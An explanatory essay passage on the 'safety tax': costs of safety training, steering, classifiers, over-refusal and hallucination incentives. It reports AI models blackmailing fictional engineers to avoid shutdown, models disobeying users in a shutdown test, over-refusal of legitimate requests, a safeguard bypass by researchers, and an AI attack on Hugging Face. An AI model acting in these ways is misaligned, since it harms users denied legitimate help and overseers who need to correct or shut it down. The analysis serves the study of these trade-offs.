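Here g is the safety gradient, and each uⱼ is a direction of length one that matters for a general ability. Suppose a model has only two weights, the safety gradient is (3, 4), and helpfulness depends only on the first weight, so u is (1, 0). The overlap is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), which still makes the model safer but doesn't change the first weight. Young describes this geometrically as moving the model at right angles to the chosen capabilities. The capability directions change as the weights change, so the program recalculates them every few steps.

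The researchers tested the method on two small open models. They first trained each model on safe answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. Some of the scores for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (resisting harmful requests) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
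| AdvGLUE (misleadingly worded tasks) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| MMLU (broad multiple-choice exam) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Instruction-following scores dropped by 0.4 points instead of 12.4, but MMLU scores dropped by 2.9 points instead of 1.4. The average gain across ten safety and capability tests rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for this model and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

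These averages are a poor guide to the method's value. Each is the mean percentage change across the tests, so a test with a tiny starting score counts far too much. Llama's score on SimpleQA started at 1.90, and was 0.28 after ordinary safety training and 3.28 with the new method. That gap of three points on one test adds almost 16 percentage points to the new method's average advantage, which is only 13 in total. The individual scores are better evidence. For example, Llama scored 57.7 for following instructions with the new method and 43.3 after ordinary safety training.

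In one comparison, ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, the new method 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general data 4 hours 5 minutes. The new method protects only the abilities that developers think to sample. When the researchers protected truthfulness alone, the model did better on factual questions but slightly worse at following instructions.

### The Safety Tax study

Models that reason at length before answering seem especially easy to damage. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers, going through the set five times. They compared two such sets. In SafeChain, each answer comes after long reasoning about the request. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.

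They then measured accuracy on three tests of maths and science, and the share of harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful requests:

| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but left the model less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. SafeChain reduced accuracy by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. Training the model to reason had more than tripled its harmful answers (first row of the table), so capability training also damaged safety.

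Training a model to reason in one short sentence may well make it worse at problems that need a page of working, but length can't be the full explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better trade-off. Huang and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar text does more damage. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek model, and a DeepSeek model trained on it lost only 1 point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Its safety also improved less, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer.

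The study is a clear warning about crude safety training, but weak evidence about what leading developers lose by making their models safer. It trained models only to imitate examples, while large companies also use reinforcement learning and can reward good reasoning in the same training run. Its measure of harm is also broad. For example, it includes a question about what the "f word" is in Spanish, which a language learner might want to know. The study did not check whether the safer models also refused harmless requests.

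Later methods have reduced the tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a slight loss usually remained. It describes work by Lin and colleagues in which merging the weights of different models was the best remedy. *SAVeR²* instead teaches the model to reason about safety first, picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and then applies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

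### Teaching good behaviour earlier

Developers can also start shaping a model's behavior before post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so many descriptions of AI systems behaving badly. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. About 1% of one model's training data was artificial articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well.

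The test described situations such as designing a successor and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added text 9%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced the figure only to 31%. The added text had covered the same situations as these questions, but the improvement was nearly as large on 1,503 questions about situations it had not covered (from 40% to 6%). The improvement also persisted after post-training. When prompts told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one.

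The paper calls the safety tax minimal because the average score on seven capability tests fell by only 2 to 4 points. Some individual scores fell further. PIQA scores fell from 66% to 55% in the model that read the new text throughout training. PIQA asks models to choose between two ways of doing an everyday task, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers trained each model only once, so part of this drop could be chance. Adding the text only in the last 1% of training kept most of the benefit and lowered the average by 2 points. It is also much cheaper, because a developer can start with an existing model.

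It is doubtful that the benefit carries over to stronger models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early tests with the same documents. Training on text about misaligned AI made OpenAI's model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of chatbots and agents, the model scored about the same whether it was trained on text about good or bad AI systems. If the safety gain disappears in the finished product, the method is of little use to a developer, even if it barely reduces the model's capabilities.

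Anthropic has had more success with training that explains why an action is right. In its earlier tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding the ethical deliberation behind them reduced it to 3%.

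Clauday reports that training on advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas also worked, with 3 million tokens of it doing as much good as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. This greatly reduces the training data needed, and so the development tax. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) reports that training on documents unrelated to the test cut misbehaviour by a factor of 3.4, and that the better-behaved models continued to behave better than the others during later reinforcement learning.

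In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason why explanations help. They trained models on documents about the principles the models were meant to follow, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described. The same examples of good behaviour fit many rules, and the documents seem to influence which rule a model learns.

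It is unclear how far Anthropic's result extends, because the dilemmas were fictional and the experiments used older Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a low blackmail rate alone is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. These figures measure conduct rather than capability, so they don't establish how large the performance tax was.

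### Adding a vector to the model's internal state

Developers can also steer an ordinary model without retraining it, much as users steer Steerling-8B. An ordinary model has no labelled concepts, but researchers can find a direction by comparing the hidden states that, for example, harmless and harmful answers produce. The average difference between them is a steering vector, v. While the model runs, a program adds it to the hidden state in some of the layers:

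new hidden state = hidden state + r × v

The number r sets the strength. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, worked out how r affects both alignment and helpfulness. They measure alignment as the share of aligned answers minus the share of misaligned ones, and prove that

alignment ≥ tanh(k × r + arctanh(A₀))

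where A₀ is the alignment without steering and k depends on the model and the vector. The function tanh rises in nearly a straight line through the middle of its range and flattens as it approaches 1. Suppose 75% of a model's answers are misaligned, so A₀ is −0.5, and k is 0.5. With r = 2.5, alignment is at least 0.60, which means that at least 80% of the answers are now aligned.

Helpfulness, measured as the chance of a correct answer, falls in proportion to the square of r when r is small. The vector is unrelated to an ordinary exam question, so it raises the scores of some answers and lowers others at random. Suppose it raises one wrong answer's score by 0.2 and lowers another's by 0.2. The model converts scores to probabilities with an exponential function, so the combined weight of the two rises from 2 to e^0.2 + e^−0.2 = 2.04, an increase of 2%. With a vector twice as large, the changes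 are 0.4 and the increase is 8%, so doubling r quadruples the wrong answers' gain in weight.

Since the gain is linear and the loss quadratic, a little steering can be worthwhile even when a lot is harmful. Suppose the gain is 4r and the loss is r²:

| r | Gain (4r) | Loss (r²) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
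| 5 | 20 | 25 | −5 |

The net benefit, 4r − r², has slope 4 − 2r, so it peaks at r = 2 and falls beyond that point. The example assumes that one unit of alignment is worth one unit of helpfulness. Someone who valued alignment twice as much would maximise 8r − r² and choose r = 4.

The theorems' two main assumptions are that the vector's effect on the last layer separates aligned answers from misaligned ones, and that its effect on unrelated questions is random. The linear and quadratic relationships also hold only for a limited range of r, since alignment and helpfulness are both bounded.

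The argument for gentle steering has a further gap. Wolf and colleagues prove a lower bound on alignment but only an upper bound on helpfulness, so their theorem shows that strong steering must reduce helpfulness but doesn't guarantee that weak steering reduces it only a little. The evidence for weak steering comes from their experiments, mainly on Llama 2 13B. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn behaviour from mostly misaligned to mostly aligned, while the model's exam answers became only moderately worse.

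They expect ordinary training to preserve helpfulness better, because it doesn't have to add random noise to unrelated answers. Steering has the advantage of letting a developer change r at any time, to choose a different point on the trade-off frontier for each use.

### A narrower range of answers

Most benchmarks give credit for one right answer, so they don't measure whether post-training has made a model's answers less varied. A contractor who judges one answer at a time wouldn't notice this loss either, but it matters to people who want variety. Suppose a model can write five good openings for a story and chooses each of them 20% of the time. A writer who asks ten times will see 4.5 different openings on average. If post-training raises one opening to 80% and lowers the other four to 5% each, the average falls to 2.6.

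InstructGPT's training objective encourages this narrowing. If reinforcement learning ran until it could improve no further, it would multiply each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward ÷ β). OpenAI normally set β to 0.02. If two answers started out equally likely and the reward model scored one 0.1 higher, meaning people would prefer it only 52.5% of the time, that answer would end up e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the other. Real training stops well short of this, but it shifts probabilities in the same direction.

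Ouyang and colleagues measured something close to this in tests of social bias, where a model chooses between two similar sentences. They recorded the entropy of each choice, which is 1 bit if the model has no preference and 0 if it is certain. The averages for the largest models were:

| Model | Winogender | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| After demonstrations | 0.50 | 0.24 |
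| After reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| With original data mixed in | 0.74 | 0.41 |

Imitating the demonstrations narrowed the model's choices most, and mixing in the original data restored their range, as it did most of the benchmark scores. But when a prompt told both models to be respectful, the final model was again more certain than GPT-3 (0.24 bits against 0.36 on CrowS-Pairs). These results come from a 2022 model choosing between two sentences, so they don't show how repetitive a novelist would find a current chatbot's plots.

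A model's confidence can also become less accurate if the model grows surer of its answers without being right more often. The narrower range of answers may not bother a customer who wants the most likely answer to a factual question, but it hurts people who ask for ten ideas and get the same few in different words.

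## Misuse safeguards and refused requests

A model that follows instructions well also follows harmful ones, as InstructGPT did when researchers asked it for toxic text. Developers add safeguards to prevent this, but the safeguards also make models refuse some legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, a problem researchers call over-refusal. In June 2026, Anthropic accepted a lot of over-refusal to release Claude Fable 5.

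### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Anthropic released one model under two names. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect signs of misuse) checking requests. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

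At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a fallback. But Fable 5 fell back on most requests about biology and chemistry, so the average is a poor guide to how often any particular user was affected. For example, if 40 of every 1,000 sessions concerned biology, and the classifiers diverted 36 of those and 10 of the other 960, the fallback would affect 4.6% of all sessions but 90% of the biology sessions. A benchmark average can hide the loss in the same way. For a biologist, Fable 5 was nearly the same product as Opus 4.8. Yet according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 with its fallback still led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8.

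Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers strict. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though they are probably harmless, and Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier model. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. A loose setting catches 90 of them and blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests, or about 1,000. A strict setting catches 99 and blocks 1%, or about 10,000. The strict setting stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, so it is worth using only if missing one harmful request is at least as bad as blocking 1,000 harmless ones. That could easily be true of requests for help with a biological weapon, especially since users whose requests are blocked still get an answer from Opus.

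In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules about what to allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The company's announcements don't include the share of blocked requests that were harmless, but the 85% allows a rough inference. If the new classifier flags nothing the old one let through, Anthropic now accepts about 85% of the biology requests the old one diverted.

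Most questions about health and coursework should now get through. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic argues that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, the release put a performance tax on biologists to spare everyone else a time-to-deployment tax.

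Users face some smaller problems too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those stopped by the biology classifier, so a biologist with a harmless question may pay for both the blocked request and the answer from Opus. It charges for these blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and it reports that false positives (blocks on harmless requests) are rarest in the categories it charges for.

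### Controllable by whom

Anthropic at first limited one kind of request without telling the user. In the system card for Fable 5, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic said it would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on frontier LLM development, such as building the infrastructure to train the largest language models (quoted in Willison, 2026). It also said that using Claude to develop competing models already broke the terms of service, so this safeguard protected Anthropic's business as well as the public.

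*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the hidden limits affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. But a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the problem was hard or the safeguard had intervened, so people whose requests were never affected also had reason to doubt their results. After a day or two of protest, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible.

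Willison reports that Anthropic had chosen invisible limits partly because they produced fewer false positives, and that it warned there would be more once the limits became visible. Presumably, people who can see each block can work out where the boundary lies, so a visible boundary needs a wider margin. The change was probably still good for users, since someone who knows about a block can take the work elsewhere.

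The US government then took control of the model away from Anthropic and its customers. On June 12, three days after the launch, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government approved restoring Mythos 5 to some US organisations on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bove (2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

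The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the method gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, but admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic's account is right, the change made the model less useful to programmers and added very little to public safety, though the company was able to sell the model again.

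How controllable Fable 5 is depends on who is trying to control it. Anthropic has more control over it than it would over a model without classifiers. The government could stop it with one order. A virologist can't get it to do virology, however carefully they word the request. Users can turn off the automatic switch to Opus, but a blocked request then pauses the conversation, so they choose only what happens after the block.

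Customers gained from being able to direct InstructGPT themselves, but that isn't evidence that they gain when the developer can overrule them. Fable 5's classifiers mostly benefit people whom an attacker might have harmed, and few of those people are choosing between chatbots.

### What the classifiers cost

Every classifier needs computing power, which the developer pays for even when the classifier blocks nothing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a system meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with one classifier for requests and another for answers. The system increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

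*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then redesigned the system. A single classifier that checked each answer together with its request was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. Anthropic next tried a small classifier that checked every exchange and passed only suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to a large classifier. The small classifier used a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, but because it checked ten times as many exchanges, it accounted for 77% of the total compute.

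The last step was to replace the small classifier with a probe, a tool that interpretability researchers use to find out what a model's internal activity represents. The probe reads the hidden state that the main model has already computed for each token:

chance that the exchange is harmful = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the calculation takes about 8,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with a billion parameters would need about 2 billion. During training, the program averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that a whole answer isn't flagged because of one odd word.

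The costs below follow from the ratios that Cunningham and colleagues report:

| Design | Compute (earlier system = 100) |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a large one if needed | about 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together if needed | about 3.5 |

The new system would add less than 1% to the cost of running a model, assuming the earlier one still added about 24%. Newer models and better engineering had already made the classifiers cheaper, and the probe then reduced their cost a further eightfold. The new system was the most robust of those tested and flagged 0.05% of live traffic. The older figure of 0.38% is based on just 19 conversations, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

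Interpretability clearly reduces the compute needed for misuse safeguards, and a modest kind is enough. A probe can detect that a conversation resembles harmful ones without anyone knowing how the model arrived at its answer. OpenAI's sparse models, which are meant to explain that, take far more compute.

Fable 5's users did not see a matching fall in blocked requests. Its classifiers cover far more subjects than the weapons in the two papers, and they diverted up to 5% of sessions at launch. A session can contain many exchanges, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Checks that need less compute made it practical to screen for more subjects. A later model, Claude Opus 5, runs a probe on every request and falls back less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity requests, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

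### Unequal costs across languages

Safety training can also make a model's answers worse even when the model doesn't refuse, and the loss may depend on the user's language. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with copies whose safeguards they had disabled. They did this by removing a "refusal direction" from each model's weights, much like permanently subtracting a steering vector. The comparison separates the effect of safety training from a model's general weakness in a language such as Thai.

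The test prompts sounded dangerous but were harmless. The researchers took 100 from each of three over-refusal benchmarks and used GPT-4o to translate them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, which made 1,800 prompts in all. GPT-5-mini then judged which of the two answers was more helpful. They define the safety cost in a language as

cost = share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the version without safeguards

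and subtract the English figure to find the extra cost. If the judge preferred the unguarded answer 60% of the time in Korean and 52% in English, for example, the extra cost for Korean speakers would be 8 points.

Safety training reduced helpfulness more in most of the other languages than in English. The difference was clear in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, which their developers promote as multilingual, and smaller in Llama 3.3. Many languages also gained less safety than English, which Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. In Chinese, safety training protected users about as well as in English but reduced helpfulness more in most of the models. Qwen3 lost little helpfulness in some languages only because its safeguards often failed to respond to those languages at all.

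Refusals explained most of the loss of usefulness on the hardest benchmark but little of it on the other two. On those, both versions usually answered, but the one with safeguards gave less practical or less complete advice, which a developer who counted only refusals would miss.

The pattern across models is more convincing than the result for any one language. Each average comes from 300 prompts, so chance could move it by about 6 points either way. The measure also records how often the guarded answer was worse, but not how much worse. The AI judge may be less reliable outside English.

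### Why helping defenders can help attackers

Better classifiers would reduce over-refusal, but some requests are identical whether the person asking is honest or not. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who suspects that a coworker plans to upset them and asks which tactics to expect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user upset a coworker but gave the supposed victim a list of tactics with sample remarks. Anyone who wanted to upset a coworker could therefore ask the supposed victim's question instead.

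They wanted to know whether a clever enough AI could always find advice that helps only the honest person. Their model is a game with three players: a defender, an attacker, and an AI that advises them. Whatever the defender gains, the attacker loses. The AI can solve problems that the other two can't, but it doesn't know who is asking, so its advice is effectively public. They prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

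- The AI always tells the defender enough to work out the best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out the best attack.
- Both players can get the same advice and understand it.

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors. A thief who gets in unseen takes 3 coins through the front door or 1 through the back. The guard's best strategy is to watch the front 75% of the time, because the thief can then expect 0.75 coins at either door. The thief's best strategy is to try the front with a probability q that makes the guard's two choices equally bad. Watching the front loses 1 × (1 − q) coins on average, and watching the back loses 3 × q. These are equal when q = 25%.

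Both halves of the problem are easy with two doors, but with thousands of possible moves, it is hard to find out which ones matter. The guard's strategy reveals which ones do, so the thief only has to solve a set of linear equations, which is much easier (assuming a widely believed conjecture in computer science).

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It assumes a single encounter, players who both know all the payoffs, and an attacker who can compute at least as well as the defender. It rules out only perfect helpfulness, so an AI that helps defenders a lot and attackers a little is still possible. It doesn't establish how good such a compromise could be.

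In a second model, the players lack information instead of computing power. In one game, treasure lies in one of two places, and the players split it if they both search the right one. Without advice, each expects half the treasure. If the AI tells only the defender where it is, the defender expects three quarters, because the attacker guesses right only half the time. If the AI tells both, each expects half, the same as without advice, so public advice helps neither player.

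Another game has four equally likely situations. Only the defender can use the information in two of them, and only the attacker can use it in the other two. Announcing every situation gives the defender an average payoff of a half. Announcing only the two that help the defender raises this to three quarters and gives the attacker nothing useful. An AI that can tell which facts favour defence can therefore help without knowing who is asking.

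Cybersecurity and biology often lack such facts. A list of flaws in a program helps its owner fix them and an intruder exploit them, and scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Mattsson and colleagues suggest two solutions, and Anthropic uses both. One is to find out who is asking, as Anthropic does when it vets organisations for Mythos 5, but this takes up honest users' time and reduces their privacy. The other is to give everyone imperfect advice, which is roughly what a fallback to Opus does, so honest users get worse answers too.

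### Whether misuse safeguards cause misalignment

Siméon Campos, an AI safety researcher, argues that strong safeguards can also make a model act against its own user. *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (2026) discusses an AI system that refused Campos's cofounder, as the computer HAL refuses an astronaut in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Campos reasons that developers train models to withstand more persistent and skilful manipulation than any person could, and that this makes the models "paranoid" about anything near a forbidden subject, so they treat legitimate users as threats.

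The argument depends only on the plausible claim that training a model to refuse one thing changes how it behaves around related things, not on the model having feelings. Li and colleagues found that the same examples of good behaviour can teach a model different values. Examples of refusing to help hackers could teach it to avoid causing harm, or to distrust anyone who mentions hacking.

The incident is weak evidence for this because it is one case, with no comparison to the same model without misuse training. An outside classifier may instead have reacted to something in a file, or the model may have misjudged the task. Models also disobey users when misuse is not at issue, as some did in the shutdown experiment with maths problems.

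Campos also points out that recent incidents cluster around cybersecurity and its testing. But Virtualization Review (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were running with reduced cybersecurity refusals when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Strong refusals therefore probably did not cause that attack, though earlier training could have had some lasting effect. A simpler explanation for the cluster is that people ask models to break into systems during cybersecurity tests.

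Campos proposes experiments that could settle the matter. One would give a model tasks that come gradually closer to hacking and measure whether it behaves worse towards the user. Another would vary trained-in refusals and outside filters separately. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would suit part of this second experiment because they share weights but have different classifiers. Campos suspects that filters alone might cause some of the problem, since a filter can end an agent's work at any moment.

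In the meantime, Campos would remove most cybersecurity safeguards but keep the biology classifiers. Campos thinks the case for this would be overwhelming if closed models such as Claude and GPT were behind more than half of recent serious attacks, because attackers would clearly be getting around the safeguards anyway. But that share doesn't include the attacks that the safeguards prevented. If 60 of 100 attacks used closed models, and removing the safeguards would have allowed another 200, then the safeguards stopped 200 of the 260 attacks that people would otherwise have made with those models.

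## How benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance

Anthropic's classifiers block questions that Fable 5 could answer well. A model can also decline a question because it doesn't know the answer, which researchers call abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short and often obscure factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
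|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini was wrong almost three times as often. When o4-mini gave an answer, it was right 24% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

### Putting a price on errors

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses k points. Over 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26k and o4-mini scores 24 − 75k. The scores are equal when k is about 0.04. So o4-mini is the better choice only if about 25 wrong answers do less harm than one right answer does good.

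If an error subtracts as many points as a right answer adds (k = 1), the scores are −4 and −51. Both are below the 0 that a program would score by answering "I don't know" to every question.

The same scoring tells a model when to answer. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model can expect p − k(1 − p) points for giving it. This is more than the zero points for abstaining when

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

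A grader who wants answers only above a confidence threshold t should deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for an error. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%.

If a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and any guess that might be right raises the expected score. A model that picks a random date for a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, so on average it will score higher than a model that always admits ignorance. Answering only above a threshold also assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 80% confident in answers that are right half the time will answer many questions it should have skipped.

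### Why some errors follow from pretraining

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would cause such errors even if the training text contained no mistakes.

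Their proof compares writing true statements with judging whether statements are true on a test. The test is half true statements and half falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can take it because the model gives each statement a probability, and we can count statements above some cut-off as "true". If there are 1,000 possible falsehoods, the cut-off is 1 in 1,000, and the model puts 300 of the falsehoods above it, the model will write falsehoods at least 30% of the time. On the test, it misjudges 30% of the false half, or 15% of all the statements. Its error rate is therefore at least twice as high in writing as on the test.

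True statements that the model rates too low have a similar effect, and the full result is

share of falsehoods written ≥ 2 × share of test misjudged − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of falsehoods. It is small when a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the total probability those statements have in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model can't do much better than chance on the test, so it misjudges nearly half the statements, which means almost every date it writes will be wrong.

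Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, and conclude that a model that doesn't hallucinate must be badly calibrated in this sense. This kind of calibration is about how often a model writes something, but a user cares about the confidence attached to an answer. A model that declines to guess birthdays it doesn't know can still accurately state its confidence in the answers it gives.

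They also estimate how many errors to expect on facts with no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of new species. A correction for the amount of data lowers the bound by about 12 percentage points with a million training examples, but by only half a point with a billion.

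This explains why models rarely get capital cities wrong, since every capital appears many times. Books and articles usually appear many times too, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Why right-or-wrong grading keeps the errors

Errors from pretraining need not remain in the finished product. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers don't make their models this cautious because the tests they use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know."

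"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks used in popular leaderboards. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to rate answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a guess could still score better than an honest "I don't know".

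The count probably overstates the problem a little. One of the nine tests, IFEval, sets tasks such as writing a long summary without commas, where a model seldom has reason to say it doesn't know. The survey also shows only what the tests reward, and doesn't measure how much those rewards change a finished model. To measure that, someone would have to train two copies of a model, one for accuracy and one for a score that penalises errors. OpenAI claims that evaluations motivate developers to build models that guess, though it accepts that they don't directly cause hallucinations. GPT-5-thinking-mini is a partial exception, since OpenAI released it even though it scored below the older o4-mini on accuracy.

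### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues published a later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), which adds an experiment on how grading affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. The researchers tried this with four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Their reported scores imply these results per 100 questions:

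| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three models and a third in the fourth, but it lowered accuracy in all four, so a developer that judged it by accuracy would reject it. For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers but also 7 right ones, so it is worthwhile if an error does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini, the threshold is about half.

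Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring in the question itself. For example, the prompt might state that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, which has the same effect as a penalty of 3. When the prompt stated the equivalent of a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score and raised GPT-5's from 18 to 30 out of 100.

The paper also reports that the check helps when the stated penalty is zero. But abstaining would have been pointless in that condition, so the researchers used a different procedure that picked the better of the two answers. The result therefore doesn't mean that abstention stopped lowering accuracy.

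Stating the rules makes accuracy a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points behind GPT-5 when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but only 4 points behind when it told both models to guess, so much of the original gap came from Claude's caution. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check because they still answered far too often.

Kalai and colleagues admit that users rarely specify how confident an answer should be, so a model could adjust well to a penalty written in an exam question and still guess when a customer asks about a train time. The scoring also allows only a full answer or "I don't know", although a person who is unsure will often say "I think so, but check".

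### Whether users want to hear "I don't know"

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argues that better benchmarks would not change the commercial incentives. According to Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, Xing thinks users would soon get frustrated and leave if ChatGPT admitted ignorance even 30% of the time. Live Science ran Xing's essay under a stronger headline, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*.

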